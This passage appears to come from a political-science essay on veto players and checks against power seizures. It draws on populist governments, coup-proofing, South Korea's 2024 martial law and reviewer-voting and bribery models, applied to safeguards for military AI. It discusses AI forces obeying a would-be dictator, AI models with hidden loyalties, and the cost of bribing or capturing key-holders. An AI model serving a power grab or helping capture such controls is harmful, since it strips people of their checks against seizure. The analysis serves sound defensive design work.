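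Case studies can follow a leader's attempt to remove particular vetoes. In *Populism's Threat to Democracy*, Weyland compared 31 populist governments in Latin America, Europe and the United States. He counts six leaders who destroyed democracy: Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Evo Morales in Bolivia, Rafael Correa in Ecuador, Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey.

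Weyland uses Tsebelis's distinction between institutional and partisan veto players. Parliamentary systems tend to have few institutional veto players, so a prime minister with a large majority can change a lot legally. But most of these systems also elect several parties to parliament, so a prime minister often depends on coalition partners, which are partisan veto players.

Hungary and Slovakia show the difference coalition partners can make. In 2010 Orbán's party won 68% of the seats in Hungary's single-chamber parliament, and the following year it passed a new constitution that strengthened the prime minister. Vladimír Mečiar had similar aims in Slovakia, where the constitution was also easy to change, but his party lacked a majority and his coalition partners were unreliable. He tried to grab power anyway, and the opposition defeated him in the 1998 election. In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi's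 partners added their own demands to his constitutional reform, and voters rejected the result in a referendum.

These cases support the idea that an additional partner whose consent is necessary can protect a democracy, but they also differed economically. Hungary's economy had shrunk by 6.6% in 2009, which discredited the governing socialists. This made Orbán popular and helped him win a majority, leaving him without partners who might have stopped him. Mečiar had no such crisis to exploit.

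Popularity mattered in presidential systems too. Fujimori closed Peru's Congress and courts in 1992, and 80 to 85% of Peruvians approved. He had taken office during hyperinflation and a brutal guerrilla war. Jorge Serrano tried a similar self-coup in Guatemala the next year and failed. Weyland defines an economic crisis as inflation above 50% a month or a fall in output of more than 5% in a year, and a security crisis as more than 5,000 insurgents fighting the state. Among presidents in systems of middling strength, only Fujimori faced and eased both kinds of crisis. Chávez, Morales and Correa governed less stable countries, where money from an oil and gas boom was enough to win them support.

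In Weyland's account, vetoes usually hold until a leader becomes popular enough to override them. He derived the conditions from the same cases they explain, so their close fit is not an independent test, and the explanation for Peru rests on a single case. In 2021, López and Luna challenged his reliance on institutions, and Weyland rejected their criticism in *Why US Democracy Trumps Populism*.

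Weyland's later count, in *Why Democracy Survives Populism* (2024), covers forty governments between 1985 and 2020, of which seven, or about one in six, led to authoritarian rule. In the study by Boese and colleagues, more than three quarters of completed declines ended in breakdown. The figures are compatible because Weyland starts counting when a populist takes office, and many populists never cause a serious decline. Carrión, in *Populism and Democracy*, accepts that the forty cases should settle whether a populist victory inevitably ends democracy, but he expects the argument over the definition of populism to continue. A definition that included more of the mild populists would lower Weyland's figure.

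Weyland thought in 2020 that President Trump was very unlikely to destroy American democracy, partly because so many veto players could obstruct him. Boese and colleagues recorded the United States as a democracy in decline from 2016, and the outcome was still unknown in 2019. Both could be right, because a democracy can decline without breaking down.

Weyland also cites a finding by the political scientist Milan Svolik that democracies about sixty years old face only a tiny risk of falling to an elected leader. Their institutions may have grown stronger with age, but fragile democracies are also more likely to have fallen before reaching sixty. A new oversight board for AI would have had no time to build up support or to show that it could survive.

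### Rival armed forces

A coalition partner can refuse to vote for a law but can do little to stop a military coup. Rulers who fear their own generals have therefore often set up presidential guards, secret police or militias outside the army's command, a practice called counterbalancing. Plotters must then persuade or defeat another armed group, which gives that group a power similar to the unwritten veto that soldiers hold collectively.

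De Bruin found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but does not make them less frequent. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) combines data on security forces in many countries with sixteen case studies. Her later book draws on more than 2,200 documents about security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, according to *6+1 Questions* (De Bruin 2021).

Of the sixteen coup attempts De Bruin examined closely, twelve failed, according to The Strategy Bridge's review of her book, *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. She explains that members of a presidential guard expect successful plotters to disband or demote them, so some of them resist. Separate forces also make it harder for plotters to coordinate in advance, but she found that this mattered much less. Madison's argument that a check needs a personal motive as well as the legal means therefore seems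 to hold for soldiers too.

Regular officers may resent a new counterbalancing force, and De Bruin found that a coup attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates one. The risk rose after rulers set up popular militias and intelligence services, but did not clearly rise after they set up presidential guards or militarised police. The case studies only partly fit this pattern. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and avoided the worst outcomes, but Kwame Nkrumah's attempt at counterbalancing in Ghana failed even though he had chosen a presidential guard.

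Creating a rival force can raise a ruler's risk of losing power at first, even if it lowers that risk later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler faces a 4% chance of a coup attempt each year and half of all attempts succeed, so the yearly chance of losing power is 2%. A rival force cuts the success rate to 30%, but resentment doubles the chance of an attempt in its first year. The ruler's risk rises to 2.4% that year, then falls to 1.2% a year. Similarly, a government that divided its military AI among several commands might be most at risk while making the change.

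De Bruin admits that a new force may be a response to coup risk rather than a cause of it, since rulers who already expect a coup are more likely both to create such a force and to face an attempt. She also found that coups seldom lead to civil war but are more likely to do so when an armed counterweight exists. Resistance that can defeat a plot can also turn it into a battle. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but the attempt of 1965 grew into a civil war.

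Other researchers have reached different results, which *Coup proofing latent concept and measurement* compares. Powell found no significant link between the number of ground combat organisations and coups, but found fewer attempts and fewer successes where paramilitary forces existed. Böhmelt and Pilster found a turning point at two equally strong military organisations. Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement, because a study that counts any paramilitary unit as a counterweight will include many that could never fight an army. A reviewer of De Bruin's book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, wanted a comparison of the old and new measures. The reviewer's own research, like De Bruin's, found counterbalancing unimpressive as a way to prevent coups.

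All of this work concerns traditional military coups. De Bruin notes that her book does not cover self-coups, and the difference is important for AI. A force outside the army's command often answers directly to the ruler, so it may protect a lawful president from his generals and later shield him from the law. South Korea's presidential guard did something like this in January 2025.

### South Korea, 3 and 4 December 2024

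Two courts convicted President Yoon Suk Yeol on charges that, around October 2024, he ordered drones to fly secretly over Pyongyang, hoping to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) adds that a drone crashed and exposed classified military information. Yoon's lawyers say the flights were a response to thousands of balloons carrying rubbish that North Korea had sent south.

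South Korea's constitution requires the cabinet to deliberate before a president declares martial law, but does not require its consent. On the evening of 3 December, Yoon called eleven cabinet members to his office. He told nine others too late or not at all. Several of those present, including Prime Minister Han Duck-soo, later testified that he told them of his decision and did not invite discussion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). An appeals court thought he had probably tried to meet the minimum requirements, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reported. The duty to consult therefore affected how he prepared the declaration but did not stop him from making it.

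Yoon declared martial law on television at about half past ten. A military decree that took effect at eleven banned political activity, including the National Assembly's. Police closed the gates of the Assembly, and soldiers began arriving by helicopter shortly before midnight.

The constitution allowed the Assembly to end martial law with the votes of a majority of all its members, so at least 151 of the 300 had to reach the chamber. Some passed through the gates before the police closed them, and others climbed the fence while a crowd gathered outside. About half an hour after midnight, soldiers broke windows and entered the building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture against the doors. Just after one o'clock, the 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet formally lifted it at about half past four, six hours after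 the declaration.

The outcome depended heavily on physical access to the building. If the police and soldiers had kept out 40 more members, only 150 would have been left to vote, and the motion would have failed even if all of them had supported it. The soldiers were armed and arrived before the vote, so they could probably have prevented it by using force quickly.

Many of the soldiers and police did not try very hard to stop the Assembly's vote. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon phoned and ordered him to have the members dragged out, and that he did not carry out the order. Yoon denied giving it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. It is impossible to say how much each contributed, because the crowd also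 gave the soldiers a reason to hesitate.

Strictly speaking, the Assembly had the power to reverse martial law, not to veto it. Martial law began without the Assembly's consent and would have continued if its members had stayed at home. To end it, the legislators whom the president wanted to keep out had to get into the chamber. Under Ackerman's proposal, emergency powers would lapse unless legislators renewed them, so blocking the building would have worked against the president. But the soldiers would still have had to accept that the powers had lapsed.

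Boese and colleagues found that legislatures can do little once a decline has begun, but they measured oversight over years, while the Assembly had to stop one sudden act for which the constitution gave it a specific remedy. South Korea had also survived an earlier decline, between 2008 and 2016. The case shows that a legislature can defeat a self-coup, but not how often the same rule would work elsewhere.

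Yoon blamed his declaration of martial law on vetoes by the opposition, which controlled the Assembly and could block his bills. His lawyers say he wanted to draw attention to the opposition's attempts to paralyse the government, as Mediafax's *Un procuror cere pedeapsa cu moartea pentru fostul președinte sud-coreean* reports. In his final statement on appeal, he said he had meant to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

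The trial court rejected Yoon's claim that he had only meant to give a warning. It found that he had sent troops and police to take over the legislature's power, arrest opponents and rule without checks for a considerable time. The ban on political activity fits that finding better than it fits a warning. Yoon's frustration may still have been real, but a leader can use obstruction as an excuse without having a good reason to act. The legislative majority he accused of paralysing the country also stopped him.

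Yoon's guard then protected him from the courts. In January 2025 investigators went to the presidential residence with a warrant for his arrest. Agents of the Presidential Security Service stopped them with barricades, according to The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest*. The Straits Times' *Top court upholds South Korean ex-president Yoon's 7-year jail sentence* reported that the agents had also practised forming human chains and put up barbed wire. Investigators arrested Yoon later that month, after many agents declined to resist a second time.

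The courts have since punished both Yoon and people who went along with him:

- **Obstruction and the cabinet meeting.** In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using the guard to resist arrest. This judgment is final.
- **Insurrection.** A district court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026. According to CNA's *Seoul court upholds ex-president Yoon's election conviction*, the judge found that he had conspired with his defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to subvert the constitutional order. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeals court plans to rule on 26 January 2027.
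- **The drone flights.** On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut Yoon's sentence from 30 years to 23.
- **The ministers.** Courts sentenced Han to 15 years and Kim to 30, as ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) reported. The justice minister received 25 years, which an appeals court later reduced. It held that a man with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional.

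### If machines had carried out the orders

Almost every stage of Yoon's failure depended on people who could refuse or delay. He needed police officers to keep members out of the Assembly, soldiers to clear the chamber, and guards to keep resisting a warrant. If drones obedient to the president had surrounded the Assembly at half past ten, members would have had the same constitutional right to end martial law by majority vote, but the 151 needed for a majority might never have met.

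Training the drones to obey the law might not have been enough. The president had the legal power to declare martial law and had just done so on television that night, and the Constitutional Court did not rule against him until four months later. Soldiers who were unsure could walk slowly and wait, but drones could do so only if their developers had decided in advance how they should respond to an order that might be illegal.

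A narrow technical rule would depend less on the machine's judgement. The software could block the drones from entering or surrounding the legislature unless its speaker approved, whatever the president had declared. It could also shut the drones down after a few hours unless the Assembly renewed their permission to operate in the capital, which would turn the Assembly's power of reversal into a real veto. Members would need a secure way to vote remotely in case they could not reach the building. None of this would help if the president could change the software without anyone else's approval, so control over updates would need at least as much protection as the vote.

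De Bruin's results transfer less easily to AI forces. Guards resist a coup partly because they expect to lose their jobs if it succeeds, a motive machines lack. Dividing AI forces between an army and a separate police service could preserve this motive if people in each service controlled that service's machines. The division would do little if both services used the same AI model with the same hidden loyalty. Two truly independent AI forces might stop a coup, but they could also fight each other, as rival human forces sometimes have.

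Weyland's cases give more reason to think some formal vetoes would survive automation, at least for a time. Mečiar's and Berlusconi's partners obstructed them by withholding votes, which required no soldier to disobey an order. A leader who still wants his changes to be lawful would face the same difficulty even if machines staffed the whole government. But the leaders who overrode such obstacles needed enormous popularity, partly so that officials and rival politicians would give way. Loyal AI forces could reduce the need for that popularity. About one populist government in six ended in authoritarian rule, but those leaders had no such forces, so the figure may understate the future risk.

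Courts would be in a similar position. The judicial index in the study by Boese and colleagues partly measures whether leaders obey rulings, and Yoon's arrest shows how much that can depend on the people guarding the leader's residence. If machines had guarded it, the investigators might have needed a technical way to switch them off. The long sentences for Yoon's ministers give future officials a reason to refuse such orders, but they would not deter a machine, so the courts could deter only the few people who decide whom the machines obey.

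## How much legitimate action do added vetoes block?

Anyone who can refuse to help with a seizure of power can also block an order that most people would welcome, or delay it until it no longer helps. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied this trade-off for voting rules in general in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They distinguished external costs, the harm a person expects to suffer from other people's decisions, from decision-making costs, the time and effort the person expects to spend reaching a decision.

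If any one member can act for the whole group, deciding takes almost no effort, but the others have to live with the result. As the rule requires more members to agree, external costs (the harm members suffer from others' decisions) fall, and decision-making costs (the burden of reaching agreement) rise. Under unanimity, nobody can impose a harmful decision on anyone else, but any member can withhold consent to get a better deal. Buchanan and Tullock included in decision-making costs the benefits lost when people fail to reach an agreement.

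Buchanan and Tullock thought a rational person who didn't know which side of future disputes they would be on would choose the rule with the lowest total cost. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they accepted that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if only the costs of deciding mattered. The best rule therefore depends on the decision, which is a reason to let one officer release an urgent repair to military AI but require ten signatures to add a commander.

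One objection to unanimity is that it can stop a project that would help most people a great deal and hurt a few people slightly. Defenders of Buchanan and Tullock reply that the winners could compensate the losers to win their consent. This may work in a dispute about money, but it would not work for a safety board, because paying a reviewer to approve a model would be bribery.

### Reviewers who make mistakes

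Buchanan and Tullock's voters disagree because they want different things. Reviewers may also share a goal and disagree because some of them are wrong. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, modelled an organisation that receives good and bad projects and cannot tell them apart reliably. Each reviewer approves a project with some probability *p*, which is higher for good projects than for bad ones. The organisation accepts a project if at least *k* of its *n* reviewers approve, which happens with probability

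Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* reviewers out of *n*.

Suppose the projects are orders to military AI forces, and each reviewer independently approves 20% of harmful orders and 90% of legitimate ones. These rates are invented to illustrate how much the rules' results differ.

| Signatures required | Harmful orders approved | Legitimate orders approved |
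|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 91.9% |

Requiring all five reviewers to sign stops nearly every harmful order, but it also stops 41% of legitimate ones, even though each reviewer approves 90% of legitimate orders. The 2-of-3 rule approves more legitimate orders than a single reviewer would and about half as many harmful ones. The 4-of-5 rule approves more legitimate orders and fewer harmful ones than three reviewers who must all agree. Much of the obstruction in this example therefore comes from requiring unanimity, and adding reviewers while allowing one refusal removes most of it.

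Whether the fifth signature is worthwhile depends on the frequency and size of gains and losses. Sah and Stiglitz combine these in a ratio, β, which is the total loss from bad projects if the organisation accepted everything, divided by the total gain from good ones. Moving from four required signatures to five blocks another 32.8% of legitimate orders and another 0.64% of harmful ones. The first figure is about 51 times the second, so the fifth signature is worthwhile only if β is above 51. If one order in 1,000 is harmful, the average harmful order's damage would have to be about 51,000 times the average legitimate order's benefit.

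Few routine orders are that dangerous. An order that could give somebody permanent control of a country might be, and requiring unanimity for such orders is defensible even though it blocks so much legitimate action. The calculation supports strict rules for a short list of acts much better than for everything an army or an AI company does.

Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more signatures, but that the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. A committee that faces a worse mix of projects should also require more signatures. Simple majority rule is best when reviewers are equally prone to both kinds of error and β is 1.

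In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) compared hierarchies with what they call polyarchies, where one approval from anybody is enough. They judged the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. That may be true for investments, where a bad project loses a limited amount of money. But in the example, if any one of five reviewers could approve an order, 67% of the harmful orders would get through.

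An organisation can also require the consent of two committees, an arrangement that Sah and Stiglitz mention but do not analyse in detail. Suppose an AI company and a government each hold a veto. If each has one reviewer, 4% of harmful orders and 81% of legitimate ones pass. If each keeps its veto but replaces its reviewer with a panel of three that decides by majority, 1.1% of harmful orders and 94.5% of legitimate ones pass.

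All these figures assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same AI summary and made the same mistakes, requiring five signatures would let through 20% of harmful orders and 90% of legitimate ones, the same as requiring one, so the extra signatures would add neither obstruction nor protection. Real reviewers' mistakes are probably somewhere between fully independent and identical.

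### Time spent waiting

An approval can also come too late. Five reviews of 12 hours each take 60 hours in sequence and 12 in parallel, so only parallel reviews would finish in time to approve a defence against an attack expected tomorrow.

Organisations often choose sequential review, though it is slower, because it saves work. In the hierarchies that Sah and Stiglitz describe, each level sees only what the level below has approved. With the approval rates above, five levels would review a harmful order 1.2 times on average and a legitimate one 4.1 times, while a committee of five would always carry out five reviews. If nearly all orders are legitimate, the hierarchy saves less than one review per order and may take five times as long. Sah and Stiglitz left delay out of their main model, but they noted that it can be expensive when competitors are active, as in a race for a patent, and AI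 developers are in a similar position.

When approval must be unanimous, it has to wait for the slowest reviewer, even if all the reviewers work at the same time. For example, if five reviewers answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 and 40 hours, approval takes 40 hours if all five must agree, but 8 hours if four are enough and the first four approve.

A refusal may also merely delay a legitimate request, which people can correct and resubmit. Under the 3-of-3 rule, a second attempt before three new reviewers would raise the approval rate for legitimate orders from 72.9% to 92.7%. But a plotter can also try again. After ten attempts, each before new reviewers, a harmful order would have a 67% chance of approval under the 2-of-3 rule, compared with 7.7% under the 3-of-3 rule and 6.5% under the 4-of-5 rule. A lenient rule that looks acceptable for one request may therefore be very weak against a persistent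 applicant. An organisation that allows appeals needs to show reviewers the earlier refusals.

### Unanimity in the laboratory

Sah and Stiglitz assume for most of their analysis that reviewers make the same errors under every rule. Buchanan and Tullock, however, expected people to behave differently once they had a veto. They predicted that voters' rewards under unanimity would be "directly proportionate to their stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness" (quoted in Hoffer and Niederjohn 2025, *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*).

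*Decision costs in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2013) tested this prediction with 48 Oxford students, who divided £20 in groups of three. Every member proposed a division and voted on all the proposals, and a computer then picked which proposal counted. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10% and the group tried again. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity. Each student played fifteen games in changing groups and was paid the earnings from one of them.

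In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Some of this gap would exist even if students voted the same way under both rules, since three people agree less often than two. But individuals also refused more often when they had a veto. When they were offered about 30% of the money, in theory roughly what they could expect from waiting, 64% refused under unanimity and 48% under majority rule. For better offers, the rule made no clear difference.

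Miller and Vanberg think the students were responding sensibly to the risk of exclusion. The next proposer can give a stubborn member nothing under majority rule, but still needs everyone's vote under unanimity. In the 22 cases where a student under unanimity refused a proposal that then counted, the average refused offer was 28% of £20, or £5.60. The next offer averaged 32% of the remaining £18, or £5.76. Holding out gained the student about 16p and cost the group £2, although 22 cases are too few to make these averages reliable.

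Unanimity also protected individual members. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing, while nearly every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30%. First-round failures cost a group about 60p on average under unanimity and 26p under majority rule. This cost was small compared with the equal share, worth more than £6, that a member could otherwise lose, because the experimenters had made delay inexpensive.

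In a later experiment, reported in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) had 101 students divide money in groups and halved the amount after each failure to agree. Groups of three started with £20 and groups of seven with £50.

| First-round proposals that passed | Groups of three | Groups of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 88% | 75% |
| Unanimity | 74% | 67% |

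The results for groups of three are close to those of the first experiment, even though a failed proposal now cost five times as much. People apparently did not become much more willing to agree when delay was expensive, which should worry anyone who expects veto holders to cooperate in an emergency. Buchanan and Tullock had also expected unanimity to cause relatively more trouble in larger groups. The gap in failure rates was instead smaller in larger groups, at 8 percentage points rather than 14, although this difference was not statistically clear. The experiment had only eight sessions, and when Miller and Vanberg allowed for similarities within each session, the evidence that unanimity itself caused more failures became weak.

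Other work suggests further sources of delay. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* describes an experiment in which every second of discussion raised the chance that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Groups still talked longer under unanimity. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2025) models negotiations in which each person privately knows how well they would do without an agreement. In the model, it takes more to satisfy veto holders under unanimity because they benefit from appearing to have little need for a deal.

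Delay can also be useful. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, studied groups dividing an amount of money that might grow if they waited. In theory, a majority may accept too small an amount now because its members fear a different majority will exclude them later. Under unanimity nobody has this fear, so the group waits whenever waiting is worthwhile. Their experiment supported this prediction. Likewise, a board that makes an AI company wait a month for a much better safety test may delay the release without blocking anything valuable.

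Hoffer and Niederjohn had seventeen groups of five choose their own voting rule for agreeing on a point on a grid. Each member lost money according to the distance between that point and the one they preferred, and collecting votes also cost money. Before each of nine rounds, the group decided how many votes to require, and no group ever required all five. Members wanted an average of 2.2 votes when votes were expensive and distance was cheap, and 3.7 when the costs were reversed.

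This is the pattern Buchanan and Tullock predicted. Hoffer and Niederjohn add that groups with easier rules earned more, but I would treat that claim with caution because two of the average group profits they report, $318 and $178.50, are higher than $150, the most that five people could have earned in a round. The experiment also cannot show which rule people would choose if one bad decision might ruin them permanently, because nobody in it could lose money overall.

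The students in these experiments bargained over money, so the results apply best to veto holders who can gain something by refusing. A state whose signature is necessary for new rules on AI chips could demand concessions before signing, much as the students did. An engineer who checks whether an order is genuine has little to gain by holding out, so errors and absences are likely to block more legitimate orders than bargaining does.

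### Armies and nuclear weapons

Armed forces have long faced this trade-off, because protections against coups, such as counterbalancing and promoting officers for loyalty, can weaken an army in war. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (2011), Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt argued that these protections reduce soldiers' leadership and initiative and make it harder for units to coordinate. In the battles they examined, the more a country had protected itself against coups relative to its opponent, the less effectively its forces fought.

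Part of this relationship may have other causes, because a weak government may both fear its officers and run its army badly. The drawbacks may also differ with AI. A ruler's promotion of an incompetent general does not reduce a drone's initiative, but drones under separate commanders could still fail to coordinate.

How much legitimate action a check blocks also depends on its design. In the earlier example of 1,000 drones, suppose that each person whose consent is necessary approves a legitimate defence of the country with probability 0.9. If 40 officers control 25 drones each, the country will usually lose part of its force, but about 900 drones will take part on average. If three people must sign before any drone can move, there is a 72.9% chance that all 1,000 take part and a 27.1% chance that none do.

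Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of this problem, which the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. A coded lock prevents a thief or rogue officer from using a weapon without the code, but it can also block a legitimate launch, because the code may not arrive if an attack has destroyed the headquarters.

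The United States has dealt with this partly by combining unanimity with spare capacity. A Minuteman missile squadron has five launch centres, each staffed by two officers. Both officers in a centre must act, and normally two centres must send the launch command. If one centre is destroyed or refuses, the others can replace it. With the approval rates used earlier, this arrangement would let through 1.5% of harmful orders and 99.4% of legitimate ones.

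American nuclear launch controls protect against impostors and rogue crews much better than against a president. Launch officers judge whether an order is authentic, and the president can lawfully order a launch without anyone else's consent. Planners accepted that risk because a missile attack might leave only minutes to respond. Copying these controls for military AI would therefore stop an outsider from commanding the machines, but a head of state planning a self-coup would still control them.

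### Stability and adaptability

The evidence so far suggests that every added veto causes obstruction to some degree. Tsebelis argued similarly that whole political systems able to commit firmly to a policy cannot respond when circumstances change. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs*, a 2010 Inter-American Development Bank working paper by Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, disputes this. It defines a policy as stable if it changes only in response to new circumstances, and adaptable if it responds to them well. The paper argues that Chile does better than Argentina on both counts.

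They agree that in a single decision, another veto makes change less likely, because it can only shrink the winset (the set of policies that can replace the status quo). Their first model adds a second period. Three parties want different policies, and unpredictable events change what is best for all of them. Those in power can lock in today's policy, for instance by writing it into the constitution. This prevents rivals from changing it later, but also prevents anyone from adjusting it when circumstances change.

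If two of the three parties hold a veto in each period, each party now in power has a one-in-three chance of being left out next time. When the parties disagree strongly and serious shocks are unlikely, the two in power will lock the policy in. If all three always hold a veto, no party fears exclusion or wants to lock the policy in, so in that case the system with more vetoes adapts better.

Their second model concerns parties that meet repeatedly. In each period, one part of the country needs the whole budget, and everybody benefits if that part gets it. The proposer may be tempted to take the money instead, but it must pay the other veto holders to agree. If each of them wants 20% of the budget in return for giving up future cooperation, a proposer who faces one other veto holder can keep 80%, while one who faces four can keep only 20%. More veto holders therefore make cheating less profitable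 and cooperation easier to sustain.

Tommasi and colleagues also compared 117 countries and found a correlation of 0.11 between their indexes of stability and adaptability, after controlling for income, region and legal tradition. The correlation is not statistically significant, but Tsebelis's view implies a negative one. Across more than 130 countries, three common measures of veto players or limits on the executive were all associated with greater adaptability. The researchers also looked at how well governments managed their spending through booms and recessions, a measure that depends less on expert opinion, and found no sign that governments with more veto players did worse.

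These comparisons give reason to doubt that more vetoes always make a government rigid, but they do not show that vetoes make it flexible. Controlling for income cut the coefficients for veto players by roughly half, so part of the original relationship may reflect how rich countries are governed. Experts may also give high ratings on everything to governments they think well of. One of the three measures describes how far a country limits its executive, not how many people can block a decision.

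The theory depends on people expecting to deal with one another again. Members of a permanent oversight board may expect this, and secure seats could make them less inclined to lock rules in or demand favours. A leader who plans to seize power expects the bargaining to end, so the prospect of future cooperation will not restrain him. The country comparisons measure how governments adjust economic policy over years. A government with many veto players could do that well and still take too long to approve an urgent order to its AI forces.

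## Can a veto point be captured?

The veto holders discussed so far make honest mistakes or bargain for themselves, but a veto holder may also act for somebody else. An outsider might capture one through bribery, threats or control of the information the holder relies on. Some outsiders want to block an act that everyone else would allow, while others want approval for an act that the veto should have stopped. A rule that makes it harder to capture a veto holder for one of these purposes tends to make it easier for the other.

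### The price of approval and the price of refusal

Suppose five people each hold a key to a country's military AI, and a plotter could bribe them for $1 million, $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million respectively. Without bribes, all five would approve a legitimate order and refuse a harmful one.

If all five key-holders must agree, a plotter has to pay $15 million to get a harmful order approved but only $1 million to block a legitimate one, because the cheapest key-holder can block it alone. If any three approvals are enough, the plotter has to pay the three cheapest key-holders a total of $6 million for either purpose. In general, under a *k*-of-*n* rule, approval costs the sum of the *k* lowest prices, and blocking costs the sum of the *n* − *k* + 1 lowest.

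| Approvals required | Price of approving a harmful order | Price of blocking a legitimate order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | $1 million | $15 million |
| 2 of 5 | $3 million | $10 million |
| 3 of 5 | $6 million | $6 million |
| 4 of 5 | $10 million | $3 million |
| 5 of 5 | $15 million | $1 million |

The 4-of-5 rule, which did well against honest mistakes, is a reasonable compromise here too. Under the unanimity rule, adding a sixth key-holder who would take a $6 million bribe would raise the cost of buying approval to $21 million but leave the cost of buying a block at $1 million. An added veto holder can't make blocking more expensive under unanimity, and one who would take a smaller bribe than any existing holder makes it cheaper.

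The example leaves out threats. A plotter must pay each person separately, but one threat can work on several people. A chief executive who can dismiss all five key-holders may have to dismiss only one before the rest give in. Five people with the same boss may therefore provide less protection than three with different bosses.

It also leaves out loyalty. When approval must be unanimous, one person who would refuse any bribe makes it impossible to buy. That person does little to prevent blocking, since the plotter can bribe someone else to block. A key-holder who already supports the plotter needs no bribe.

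The risk of detection also grows with each person the plotter approaches. If each has a 20% chance of reporting the approach, the plotter has an 80% chance of approaching one person without being exposed, but only a 33% chance of approaching all five. Blocking is also easier to disguise, because someone who refuses an order can claim to be cautious.

A plotter may offer key-holders a share of power after the seizure instead of money. Forethought points out that a successful coup leader could use AI to replace even his closest allies. Key-holders who understand this should distrust such promises and demand payment in advance, which would make them more expensive to capture.

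Outsiders might also capture the university committees that Sahoo and colleagues propose. Governments have used national security as an excuse to suppress research into pollution and official violence, and could use a veto in the same way. Sahoo and colleagues propose safeguards that include a narrow scope, published decisions, appeals, international observers and an expiry date for each veto. They argue that imperfect oversight is better than none, but they have not tested these safeguards.

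The safeguards in the sample charter mainly address capture that blocks harmless projects. The committee of eight can stop a transfer with five votes, so blocking a harmless project requires capturing five members, while ensuring that a dangerous one goes ahead requires capturing only four. The charter lets researchers appeal against a veto and requires the committee to review each veto every year. Both provisions help correct a wrongful refusal, but neither would help much if four captured members had let a weapon through.

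### How checks can make a leader cheaper to buy

The key-holders' prices were fixed, but a system of checks may change how much it costs to bribe a politician. *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this effect, built to explain why voters in several Latin American countries had supported removing limits on their presidents. Venezuela's new constitution won 72% of the vote in 1999, Ecuador's 64% in 2008 and Bolivia's 61% in 2009.

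The model has a poor majority and a rich minority. The government can tax incomes up to a maximum rate, then give the money to the poor, give it to the rich or let politicians keep it. Politicians care about both their own money and the income of the group they come from. An extra dollar matters less to them the more they already have.

Events happen in this order:

1. Voters decide in a referendum whether the constitution will include checks and balances.
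2. They elect a president and a legislator. The poor are the majority, and they choose a president from their own group.
3. Everyone learns whether the rich are organised well enough to offer bribes. The probability of this is *q*.
4. If they are, they offer the politicians money in return for particular policies.
5. Without checks, the president decides everything. With checks, he sets taxes and payments to each group, but the legislator can change how the two politicians divide any money left for themselves.

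Without checks, the president taxes as much as he can, keeps some of the money and gives the rest to the poor. He already has the policy he likes best. Any bribe large enough to change his mind would cost the rich more than they would gain, so they don't offer one.

With checks, the legislator would take any money the president tried to keep, so the president leaves nothing for either of them and the poor receive all the revenue. This is the best result for the poor if nobody offers a bribe. But a president with no money from office values the first dollars of a bribe very highly, so the rich can buy him with a small one.

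Suppose taxes raise 100, an unchecked president would keep 20, and politicians care so much about money that a bribe can buy all the revenue.

| Constitution | If the rich cannot bribe | If the rich can bribe |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | Poor receive 80, president keeps 20 | The same |
| Checks | Poor receive 100, president keeps nothing | Rich receive 100 and pay the president less than 20, poor receive nothing |

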